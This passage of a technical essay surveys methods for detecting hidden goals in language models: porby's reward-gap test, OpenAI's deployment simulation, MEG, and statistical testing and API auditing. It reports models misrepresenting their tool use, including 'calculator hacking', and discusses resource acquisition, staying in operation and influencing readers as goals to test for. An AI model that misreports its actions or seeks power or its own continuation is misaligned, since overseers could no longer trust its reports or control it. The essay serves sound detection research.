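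OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Across nine kinds of disallowed content, there were 13 cases in which a new model's rate differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

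The choice of conversations had a moderate effect on these errors. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI notes that people who volunteered to share their chats may not have shared the more sensitive ones. Most of the largest errors arose instead because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the released model works. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

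Realistic conditions are especially hard to reproduce when a model uses tools. Williams and colleagues, working with about 120,000 records of coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, had a second language model supply the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. The same method would also help a tester who wants a base model to continue an agent's records.

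Even samples of this size miss rare behaviour. With about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, the team calculated that it could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. The team's limit is higher because it assumed that its audit would need ten examples to notice a new kind, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Williams and colleagues write that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to produce misbehaviour and correcting the estimates afterwards.

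Like porby's test, OpenAI's method keeps a real prefix and regenerates what follows, but it compares a model's simulated replies with the same model's later replies to real users, instead of with a recorded human continuation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 198 replies per 100,000 that misrepresented the use of tools, and the actual figure was 207. Such a small difference would count against a goal in porby's test, but here it means that the simulation was realistic and the model misrepresented its use of tools in both settings. OpenAI's checks also cover a single reply and look mainly for already defined types of misbehaviour, so they could miss a preference that takes several replies to have an effect.

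Applying porby's test to an assistant would require a standard for what it should have written. He suggests using the base model's predictions as an approximate standard for a fine-tuned version, assuming the base model has no goals of its own. The difference between the two models' predictions would then include everything fine-tuning changed, and developers intended most of those changes.

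## Choosing the reward functions to test

porby raises an objection to his own test: nobody knows of any hard constraint on which goals a model could learn. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, he writes that scanning every possible reward function would suffice but is intractable.

Testing every possible reward function would also be useless. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different continuations of 200 tokens, and a reward function can give each of them any score. One function gives 1 to every continuation that the model produces more often than it occurs in real text, and 0 to all the others. Its expected gap is above zero for every imperfect model, so the test would flag every real model. With a finite sample, even a perfect predictor would fail, because some function gives 1 only to the continuations that the predictor happened to generate. The tester therefore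 has to write a limited list of rules that describe plausible goals before looking at the generated text.

porby's reply to his own objection is that some goals are far more likely than others, and that detecting any goal at all would be important information. This is a good defence of a positive result from a short list. If the list turns up nothing, the tester has learned only about the goals on it and others closely related to them.

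### Goals worth including

porby considers a goal of making future predictions easier to be one of the most obvious candidates. To test for it, the tester could take a continuation of 200 tokens and average the log-probabilities that the model gives to the last 100. The rule skips the first 100 because steering there would pay off later. It helps to have an unrelated predictor score the same texts, since they may be easy only for the model that wrote them. Ordinary prediction errors can also make generated text more predictable than real text, so a gap under this rule is weak evidence by itself.

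Other candidates are goals that would help with almost any further goal, such as gaining resources, staying in operation and influencing the reader. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure of this usefulness called POWER, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. POWER is the best result an agent can attain from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent will settle permanently into one of several outcomes, and each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The best outcome it can reach is worth 0.75 on average if it can choose among three, but 0.5 if it can reach only one. Money, access to computers and staying switched on all keep more outcomes available.

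A rule for resources could count the accounts, permissions and machines that an agent holds at the end of a record but did not need for its task. A rule for continued operation could give a point if someone tries to shut a system down and it is still running when the passage ends. Influence is harder to score, but the tester could ask people how likely they would be to do what each version of a letter requests.

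Fine-tuning could give the model new goals, such as winning the user's approval or prolonging the conversation. To test for approval-seeking, the tester could score replies with a model that predicts how highly users would rate them. To test for prolonging the conversation, the tester could give a point to every reply that ends with a question or an offer of more help. This second score depends on how a reply ends, so the tester must use complete replies and can't cut the generated one to the length of the recorded one.

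A separate rule for each quality works better than a combined score. porby describes a model whose training rewards only the sum of a niceness score and a correctness score. Such a model could earn a high total by being very nice and not very correct. If its replies gained 0.3 points in niceness and lost 0.3 in correctness, a rule that measured the sum would show no gap.

A base model has had no such fine-tuning, so for a base model these rules serve mainly as a control. If a base model and its fine-tuned version both end replies with a question too often, fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause. The control isn't perfect, because a base model's training data may include replies written by assistants.

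### Turning a goal into a score

The simplest scorer is an ordinary program. It can count brand names, check who won a chess game, or run a piece of code and record which files it deletes. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. But a program that searches for "buy" and "order now" will miss a sentence such as "Your kitchen deserves one of these". If the model uses stock sales phrases less often than people do, it will seem to urge fewer purchases than it really does, compared with the real text.

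A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled can recognise such sentences. Its mistakes do little harm if it makes them at the same rates in both kinds of text. In the earlier example, people urge a purchase at 10% of the ten places in a review, and the model does so at 12%. If the classifier recognises 80% of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag an average of 1.25 sentences per review for people and 1.40 for the model. The measured gap is then 0.15, compared with a true gap of 0.20.

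A classifier's mistakes are worse when its error rates differ between recorded and generated text. Suppose the model urges purchases as often as people do, but in more standard phrases, so the classifier recognises 90% of the model's attempts. The reported figures are then 1.35 for the model and 1.25 for people, a gap of 0.10 even though the true rates are equal. Before using a classifier, the tester should have people label a sample of each kind of text and compare the classifier's error rates on the two.

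A language-model judge can apply criteria that are hard to reduce to labelled examples, such as whether a letter exploits the reader's loneliness. It costs more per text, and its scores can change with the wording of its instructions. The greatest risk for this test is that the judge gives higher scores to machine-written text, or to text that resembles its own. This bias would create a gap between continuations and real text for every model tested, under any rule that involved quality or persuasiveness. Using the tested model as its own judge would be especially unwise.

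The judge shouldn't know which continuations came from the model, but hiding the labels won't help if it responds to style. A better check is to have the judge score continuations by several unrelated models. If they all score higher than the recorded text by the same amount, the judge's bias is a more likely explanation than a shared goal. The tester can also have people rewrite some of the recorded continuations in a machine-like style without changing what the text urges the reader to do. Any resulting change in the score is the judge's error. If a program can compute the score, it is a better choice than a judge.

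### Why a gap does not identify the goal

Goals tend to have side effects. For example, a review that urges the reader to buy something usually praises it too, so a model biased towards either urging or praise will write more of both.

Suppose that people praise the product in half of their reviews and urge a purchase in 40%, and that they do both in 30%. A goal can be represented by weighting the true distribution towards a reward:

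P_β(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) · exp(βR(x, y)).

The number β is the tilt strength. At β = 0 the model predicts accurately, and at β = ln 2 (about 0.69) each extra point of reward doubles a continuation's weight. The table shows what two models with β = ln 2 would write, one favouring purchases and the other praise.

| Reviews that contain | People | Model favouring purchases | Model favouring praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
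| Praise and urging | 30% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Praise only | 20% | 14.3% | 26.7% |
| Urging only | 10% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Neither | 40% | 28.6% | 26.7% |
| Any praise | 50% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Any urging | 40% | 57.1% | 46.7% |

The model that favours purchases has a gap of 17.1 percentage points for urging purchases, but also one of 7.1 points for praise. A tester who checked for praise but not purchases would find a real bias but wrongly describe it as a bias towards praise.

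With both rules on the list, the tester can separate these two goals. Among reviews that urge a purchase, 75% of those written by people praise the product. The figure is also 75% for the model that favours purchases, so its extra urging accounts for all of its extra praise. For the model that favours praise, the figure is 86%. But this only works for rules that the tester thought of. The model might instead favour text that sounds like an advertisement, and urging and praise might both be side effects.

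For small β, the gap under any rule is approximately β times the covariance, in accurate text, between that rule and the reward the model favours. A rule can therefore detect a goal that isn't on the list if the two are correlated. But all the rules correlated with that goal will tend to show gaps together, so ten positive results may come from a single bias, and the rule that describes it best may not be among them.

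*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that reward functions can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour even when they aren't correlated. The paper describes behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions. If nothing is known about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. For example, a chess player who loses every game may want to lose and be good at it, or may want to win and reliably choose the worst move.

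The second account is more contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such accounts. The simplest explanations include a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour, and a reward that gives a point for whatever the agent actually does. Also, any reasonable pair of planner and reward has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite reward. This argument is only partly formal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply.

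Their subject is human preferences, but a language model has its own version of the reward that pays for whatever the agent does. Let

R(x, y) = ln [P_model(y | x) / P_true(y | x)].

Weighting the true distribution by exp(R) gives exactly the model's distribution. This holds for any pattern of errors, even a random one, as long as the model never writes anything with a true probability of zero. The existence of a reward that fits the errors is therefore no evidence of a goal. A gap between the two distributions is stronger evidence of a goal when a short rule, written in advance, accounts for errors in many different contexts.

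*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards remain possible even with a known planner and unlimited data. Suppose one rule gives a point for a White win in chess. A second rule also gives White points for each piece captured, then takes those capture points back when the game ends. If White wins after capturing pieces worth 30 points, the second rule gives 1 + 30 − 30 = 1. The two rules have the same gap in every set of finished games, so the test can't show whether a model values captures along the way. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

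Skalse and colleagues also prove that when a reward can depend on the resulting state, data from one environment may place no limit on the value of an action whose consequences are different in another. Suppose an agent sends an email that gets a reply half of the time. Sending it is worth 0.5 on average if the reward is 1 for a reply and 0 for silence, and also if the reward is 100 for a reply and −99 for silence. An agent that maximises its average reward will behave identically under both. But if the agent moves to an office where everyone replies, sending an email is worth 1 under the first reward and 100 under the second. A tester who finds a gap in product reviews therefore has not learned what the model would do with control of a bank account.

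A recent experiment shows how hard it is to identify a model's goal from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid with walls towards a goal square. One version contained a key but no door to open with it. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

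The model may have picked up keys because it liked having them, because it assumed it would need one, or because it had learned from descriptions of games that players pick keys up. A rule that counted keys would not distinguish between these reasons. Ability also affects the results. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, although its instructions named the same goal. A tester who scored only whether it reached the goal square could mistake a lack of ability for a weaker goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity as well as its moves.

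Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that an observer can always describe a goal in finer detail. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer defines the agent and its possible goals.

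This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify a model's goal. It matters less for porby's purpose, because a model that favours quick White wins and one that favours any White win are both poor foundations for a corrigible system.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The reward gap measures how much a score changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given utility function. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

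In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. For a single decision d in situation s, the observer predicts with

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where U is the utility function and β is how reliably the mouse pursues it. The observer chooses the β that predicts best. MEG is the average log-probability of the mouse's actual choices under this prediction, minus the average under random guessing. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best β is ln 2, which correctly predicts 80%. The average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

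Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves MEG unchanged. A system that acts at random scores zero, and so does one whose actions can't affect the utility. An observer who doesn't know the goal can use a neural network to search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

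MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. An agent that made 10% of its moves at random and otherwise chose the best move scored 2.4 for the environment's actual reward and 26.1 for the utility function that the search found. At 50% random moves, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. Both scores fell as behaviour became more random, but the utility function that best predicts an agent's behaviour can be quite different from the one its designer used.

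They also enlarged the goal area and tested an agent that acted optimally for each size. The score for the actual reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The score for the fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its path better. This suggests testing narrow reward functions as well as broad ones. For example, a model that promotes one brand of kettle may show only a faint bias under a reward function that counts all purchases.

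Their results also give some support to testing for intermediate ends. If an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome must be at least as high as its MEG for the distant one. In their words, an agent directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". Money doesn't meet this condition, because a model could also affect a distant outcome by persuading people. Only the text a language model writes is sure to meet it. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model against its own text would not be very insightful, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation has the highest possible score for its own actions.

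Random guessing is also a poor baseline for a language model. Any coherent English sentence is so unlike a random string of tokens that every competent model would seem strongly goal-directed. A tester could adapt the measure by using real text as the baseline, and asking how much a tilt towards R improves the prediction of the model's text:

max over β of [β · (mean R of generated text) − ln(mean of exp(βR) over recorded text)].

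For the model in the table that favours purchases, this measure gives 0.060 nats per review under the purchase rule and 0.010 under the praise rule. The purchase rule clearly describes the model better. Adding 100 points to every review's score would change neither figure, so the measure avoids the problem with percentages in the earlier example of four reviews. However, when rewards can be very large, a few extreme texts can dominate the average of exp(βR).

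### Many rewards at once

Xu and Rivera ask whether a policy (a rule for choosing actions) is nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones that reward only a few states. This avoids having to choose a particular goal. They define goal-directedness as the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and then finding a policy that does well on it, divided by the probability of getting the policy by choosing actions at random. A version that emphasises sparseness compares policies for sparse rewards with policies for rewards spread over every state.

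These probabilities can't be calculated directly for a large system, so the method uses a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a policy a probability c of having come from a reward, the ratio is c/(1 − c).

They generated 10,000 artificial environments with ten states and four actions each, then calculated optimal policies for half of them and used random policies for the other half. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy stayed in the same state indefinitely, which optimal policies did less often. Optimal policies also tended to pass through states with more exits, as one would expect if keeping options open is useful for many goals. But with the same features, the classifier could not properly separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards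 spread across all states.

Xu and Rivera ran a harder test in Taxi, a simple game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to label the training policies well, so Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in some ordinary policies to trap the taxi in pointless loops. This should have made the policies look less goal-directed, but their ratings barely changed. They took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were responding to something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stayed where it was. They call these tests inconclusive.

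Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. They calculated the loss on every token for some copies, and on one or ten randomly chosen tokens per sequence for others. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could still rank the three kinds of copy in the right order when the problems came from a different set. This is weak evidence about goals, because the loss on one random token is still log loss, and the true probabilities still minimise it. Training on one token gives a model less feedback, but no more incentive to take later tokens into account than training on all of them. The result shows that a classifier can detect a difference in training, but their claim that this difference corresponds to goal-directedness needs separate evidence.

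For the same reason, their method cannot yet replace a list of rules. A random reward over states makes sense in a small grid, but a random reward over texts would mostly favor arbitrary strings of words. Someone would have to decide which features of a text could matter to a goal, as porby's tester must.

### Training a network to recognise goals

porby suggests leaving part of that choice to a neural network. It would look at a model's output probabilities and learn to recognise the bias that a goal produces. To create training examples, the tester would take predictors and condition them on known goals, for instance by having them continue text as someone who wants the reader to buy a kettle would. The network would see the resulting probabilities and learn to name the goal.

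He expects this to work better if the network also has some knowledge of the accurate probabilities, because it can then learn from how the predictor's probabilities differ from them. Without that knowledge, the network could easily confuse the two levels of goal, since a predictor that accurately continues a salesman's letter produces much the same probabilities as one biased towards sales. The accurate probabilities are rarely available for ordinary text, so early versions would probably have to use artificial data whose true frequencies the tester had set.

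porby thinks it might be easier to train a network to say only that some goal is present. Such a detector would need examples from a very large number of goals. To find out whether it had learned anything general, the tester could leave whole families of goals out of training, such as everything to do with money, and check whether the network still recognised them. The tester should also include models with large errors but no goal, because the network might otherwise learn to detect inaccuracy. The Taxi classifiers had low error on examples like those in their training set, and only the altered policies exposed the problem.

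porby acknowledges that a detector trained to name goals could recognise only goals like those it had already seen. Training on more of them would widen its range, but the examples would still come from goals that someone had thought to give a predictor. If a model acquired a goal that no person has ever had, there might be nothing similar in the training set.

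## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Even a perfect predictor will rarely have a reward gap of exactly zero, because its continuations and the recorded ones are separate random draws. The pseudocode in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* leaves the tester to decide which gaps look suspicious. A statistical test replaces that judgement with a p-value, the probability that a predictor with no bias would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

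### Comparing within pairs

The reward gap is the average of N differences, one for each prefix. Its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if the tester repeated the test with new sequences, is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. In the earlier example, each review has ten places where the writer could urge a purchase, and people do so at 10% of them and the model at 12%. The differences have a standard deviation of about 1.40, so the standard error with 400 reviews is 0.07. The true gap of 0.20 is nearly three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

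Pairing also makes the test more precise. If differences between prefixes account for three-quarters of the variance in the scores, a tester who compared generated texts with unrelated real texts would need four times as many texts for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same paired analysis for comparing two language models on the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for both.

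The formula for the standard error assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten reviews by one unusually pushy writer may all urge more purchases than their first halves would suggest, so they carry less information than ten reviews by different people. Ten pairs made by cutting the same text at different points carry even less, because their recorded continuations overlap. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for questions sharing a passage. A tester who ignored this could mistake noise for a highly significant gap.

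### Flipping the signs

The usual way to turn a standard error into a p-value assumes that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. A permutation test doesn't make this assumption, which is a poor one if most differences are zero and a few are very large, as they would be for a rule that counts deleted files.

If the model predicts accurately, the generated and recorded continuations come from the same distribution, and swapping them would make no difference to how likely the data are. A difference of +2 was therefore just as likely to be −2. The tester can use this as follows:

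1. Calculate the average of the real differences.
2. Give each difference a plus or minus sign at random and recalculate the average.
3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of all 10,001 averages, including the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

In the earlier example with four reviews, the differences under reward A were 1, 1, 0 and 2. Flipping the sign of the zero changes nothing, so there are eight possible patterns of signs. Only two of them, all plus and all minus, give a total as far from zero as the observed 4, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. With five non-zero differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so a result can't be significant with fewer than six non-zero differences, however large they are. If several reviews come from one writer, the tester should flip all their signs together.

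### Ranking the recorded continuation

The recorded text has only one continuation for each prefix, but the model can generate many. Suppose it generates k, and the tester ranks them together with the recorded one by score, breaking ties at random. If the recorded continuation comes from the same distribution as the generated ones, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to k + 1. With nine generated continuations, for example, it should come last for about 10% of prefixes. If the model is biased towards the reward, the recorded continuation will come near the bottom more often than expected by chance.

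A rank test is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than a test of the average. It can also find differences that leave the average unchanged. Suppose half the writers urge a purchase twice and the other half never do, while the model always urges it once. The reward gap is zero, but the recorded review always ranks first or last. A model can easily make this kind of error without having a goal, so a tester who mainly wants to find a bias in one direction should also look at the average rank.

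Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used ranks to check whether companies that rent out access to a published model are running that model. A company could run a compressed version to save money, or add hidden instructions. For each of 100 prompts, they obtained one response from the service, which took the place of the recorded continuation, and 100 from a genuine copy of the model. They used the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far the sorted ranks are from being evenly spread.

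The test's score was the average logarithm of each token's rank among the genuine model's likely next tokens. The simulations varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the detection rate was between 0.86 and 0.90 for models with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. For two of the three models compressed to 8 bits, it was 0.05, about the rate of false alarms. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

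Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) earlier addressed the same problem in *Model Equality Testing* by comparing responses token by token. With about ten samples per prompt, their test detected compressed, watermarked and otherwise altered models at a median rate of 77.4%. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution from the published weights. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a Llama model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect.

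Gao and colleagues' method squares the difference for each prompt before averaging, so opposite biases in reviews of books and kitchen equipment would not cancel out. But it needs at least two samples from each side for the same prompt. porby's tester has only one recorded continuation per prefix, so they would have to calculate a separate gap for each kind of review to look for such biases.

### How many pairs a test needs

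The power of a test is its probability of detecting a bias that really exists. It depends on the shift d, which is the model's true gap divided by σ, the standard deviation of scores for different continuations of the same prefix. With one generated continuation per prefix, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

N = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The factor of 2 accounts for variation in both continuations. For a shift of d = 0.2, the formula gives about 392 pairs, and a shift half as large needs four times as many.

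Generating m continuations for each prefix and averaging their scores replaces the factor of 2 with 1 + 1/m. Four continuations reduce the requirement from 392 prefixes to 245, and ten reduce it to 216. The requirement can't fall below 196, because averaging doesn't reduce the variation in the recorded continuations. Using 216 prefixes instead of 392 also means generating about 2,160 texts instead of 392, so it is worthwhile only when suitable real text is scarce. When comparing two models, however, the tester can sample both repeatedly. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to 7.5.

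These figures assume that the reward function exactly matches the model's goal. If its scores correlate at ρ with those of the reward the model actually favours, a weak bias of d shifts them by only about ρd. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a bias of d = 0.2 takes about 1,570 pairs.

### Testing many rewards at once

A perfect predictor tested with 1,000 reward functions will have about 50 gaps that are significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, the tester would count a gap as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarms across all the tests to at most 5%.

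This is a much stricter standard, but it doesn't take a thousand times as much data. For a shift of 0.2 and 80% power, the requirements are:

| Reward functions | Pairs with one generated continuation per prefix | Prefixes with unlimited generated continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 392 | 196 |
| 10 | 666 | 333 |
| 100 | 934 | 467 |
| 1,000 | 1,199 | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,980 | 990 |

Testing a million reward functions takes only about five times as many pairs as testing one. A tester with a few thousand pairs therefore has little reason to limit the number of reward functions, except for the work of writing the rules and running the scorers.

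Correcting for the number of comparisons changes conclusions in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many reward functions measure similar things, such as urging a purchase and praising the product. The tester can avoid this by applying each random pattern of sign flips to all the reward functions at once, dividing every resulting gap by its standard error, and recording the value furthest from zero. A real gap is significant if, after the same division, it is further from zero than 95% of the recorded values. If all 1,000 reward functions were near copies of one another, the threshold would be about 2 standard errors, compared with 4.06 under Bonferroni. This method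 also needs fewer random patterns. About 1,000 patterns are enough to estimate a 5% threshold reasonably well, whereas an individual p-value below 0.00005 requires at least 20,000.

No correction helps with a rule that the tester wrote after reading the continuations. The tester must check such a rule on new sequences.

### Why the loss can hide a detectable bias

A consistent bias can raise the log loss very little, as the earlier review example showed. The tilted distribution from earlier shows how general this is. The model multiplies the accurate probability P(y | x) by exp(βR(x, y)), then divides by Z(x), the average of exp(βR) under P, so that the tilted probabilities P_β add up to 1. The reward R has mean μ and variance σ² under P.

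For small β, the tilt raises the average reward by about βσ². Dividing by σ gives the shift in standard deviations:

d = βσ.

Now consider the loss. On a recorded continuation y, the model's loss exceeds the accurate distribution's loss by

ln P(y | x) − ln P_β(y | x) = ln Z(x) − βR(x, y).

The average of this over recorded continuations is ln Z(x) − βμ. For small β, ln Z(x) is approximately βμ + β²σ²/2. The terms in βμ cancel, so the average extra loss is

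β²σ²/2 = d²/2 nats per continuation.

The approximation works well even for fairly strong tilts. In the earlier table, the model that favoured purchases had β = ln 2, and people urged a purchase in 40% of reviews. The formulas give a gap of 16.6 percentage points and an extra loss of 0.058 nats, while the exact figures are 17.1 points and 0.059 nats.

A bias of d = 0.2 therefore raises the model's loss by 0.02 nats per continuation, or 0.00008 nats per token if the continuation has 256 tokens. The soft prompt that porby optimised for TinyLlama lowered TinyLlama's loss by about 500 times as much. Yet a tester with the right reward function has an 80% chance of detecting the bias from 392 pairs, or about 100,000 generated tokens. The loss alone would not reveal the bias, because it also includes the entropy of the text, and the entropy of English reviews is not known to five decimal places.

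Training pushes only weakly against small biases because, by the formula, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the bias. A bias half as strong adds only a quarter as much loss.

A tilt is also an efficient way to gain reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, studies reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model, for which the tilted distribution is the ideal result. He shows that the gain in average reward is at most

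σ · √(2 · KL),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the original. The result applies when extreme rewards are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance σ². If the divergence is d²/2, the limit is dσ, which is exactly what a small tilt achieves. Mroueh's divergence is an average over the new model's text, while the extra log loss is an average over recorded text, but for small tilts the two are nearly equal.

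### What a low loss guarantees

A model's errors need not have the form of a tilt. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap whatever the errors look like:

|gap| ≤ √(K/2),

where K is the model's average extra loss per continuation in nats. If K is 0.02, the gap can't exceed 0.1. A small tilt can come very close to this limit. A reward that gives one point to half of all accurate continuations has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a shift of d = 0.2 is a gap of 0.1.

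For larger errors, the bound quickly becomes useless. An extra loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2.56 nats over 256 tokens, which gives a bound of √1.28, or about 1.13. The gap for a reward between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, so at this length the bound gives no information once the extra loss reaches 0.0078 nats per token. For the bound to guarantee a gap below 0.01, the extra loss would have to be less than a millionth of a nat per token. Nobody could verify that a model had met this standard, because the entropy of real text is unknown.

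Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that training has minimised the loss. They define a distinguisher as a rule that reads a prefix and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's k tokens and its average output on the recorded ones. This advantage is porby's reward gap for a reward of 0 or 1, averaged over cuts at every position in the text.

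Cao and Vempala's theorem is about recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a limited memory forward. They fix a window of k tokens, a tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguisher's size and running time. They then prove that minimising next-token loss at just two network sizes will, with probability at least 0.9, yield a model for which no recurrent distinguisher within those limits has an advantage above ε. The required network size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the distinguisher's size, but doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

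The proof uses a tilt in reverse. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, with an advantage of α. The proof divides the text into blocks of k tokens, multiplies the model's probability for every block that gets a 1 by exp(−α), and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a suitable choice of where the blocks start, this lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token.

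A somewhat larger network can contain both the original model and the distinguisher, so it can make this correction itself. So if moving to the next network size lowers the minimum loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher within the limits can have an advantage of more than ε over the smaller model. For ε = 0.1 and a window of k = 256 tokens, that threshold is about 0.00001 nats per token. Because the loss can't fall below zero, it can fall by this much only a limited number of times, and a size chosen at random from a large enough range will probably meet the condition.

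The theorem doesn't require anyone to know the distinguisher, so it covers yes-or-no rewards that no tester has thought of, provided that a small enough network can compute them. The size limit matters because, as shown earlier, a reward that gives 1 to everything the model overproduces will show a difference for any imperfect model. Computing that reward generally requires both the model's probabilities and the true ones, so a network that did this would usually exceed the limit.

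This is good theoretical support for porby's view that log loss discourages goals along with other errors, but the assumptions are demanding:

- The network must have the lowest loss of any network within the limits on size, memory and running time. Gradient descent offers no such guarantee.
- The loss is an average over the true distribution, not a finite training set. Cao and Vempala leave the question of how much data this would take to future work.
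- The prefixes come from the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar text.
- The proof is for recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers.
- The model may need an enormous amount of time. The bound on its running time includes 2ᵏ raised to a power proportional to k/ε².

Cao and Vempala think the long running time is unavoidable for some texts. Their example is a document that gives a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them and testing whether each is prime, but finding them is believed to be intractable. A rule that gives a point for correct factors would therefore show a large gap for any practical model, whether or not the model had a goal.

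### When a difference is large enough to matter

With a million pairs, a tester could detect a shift of 0.004 standard deviations. Real models make so many small errors that, with enough data, almost every reward function would show a significant gap. Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case when they applied Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. The test flagged the model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each response. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

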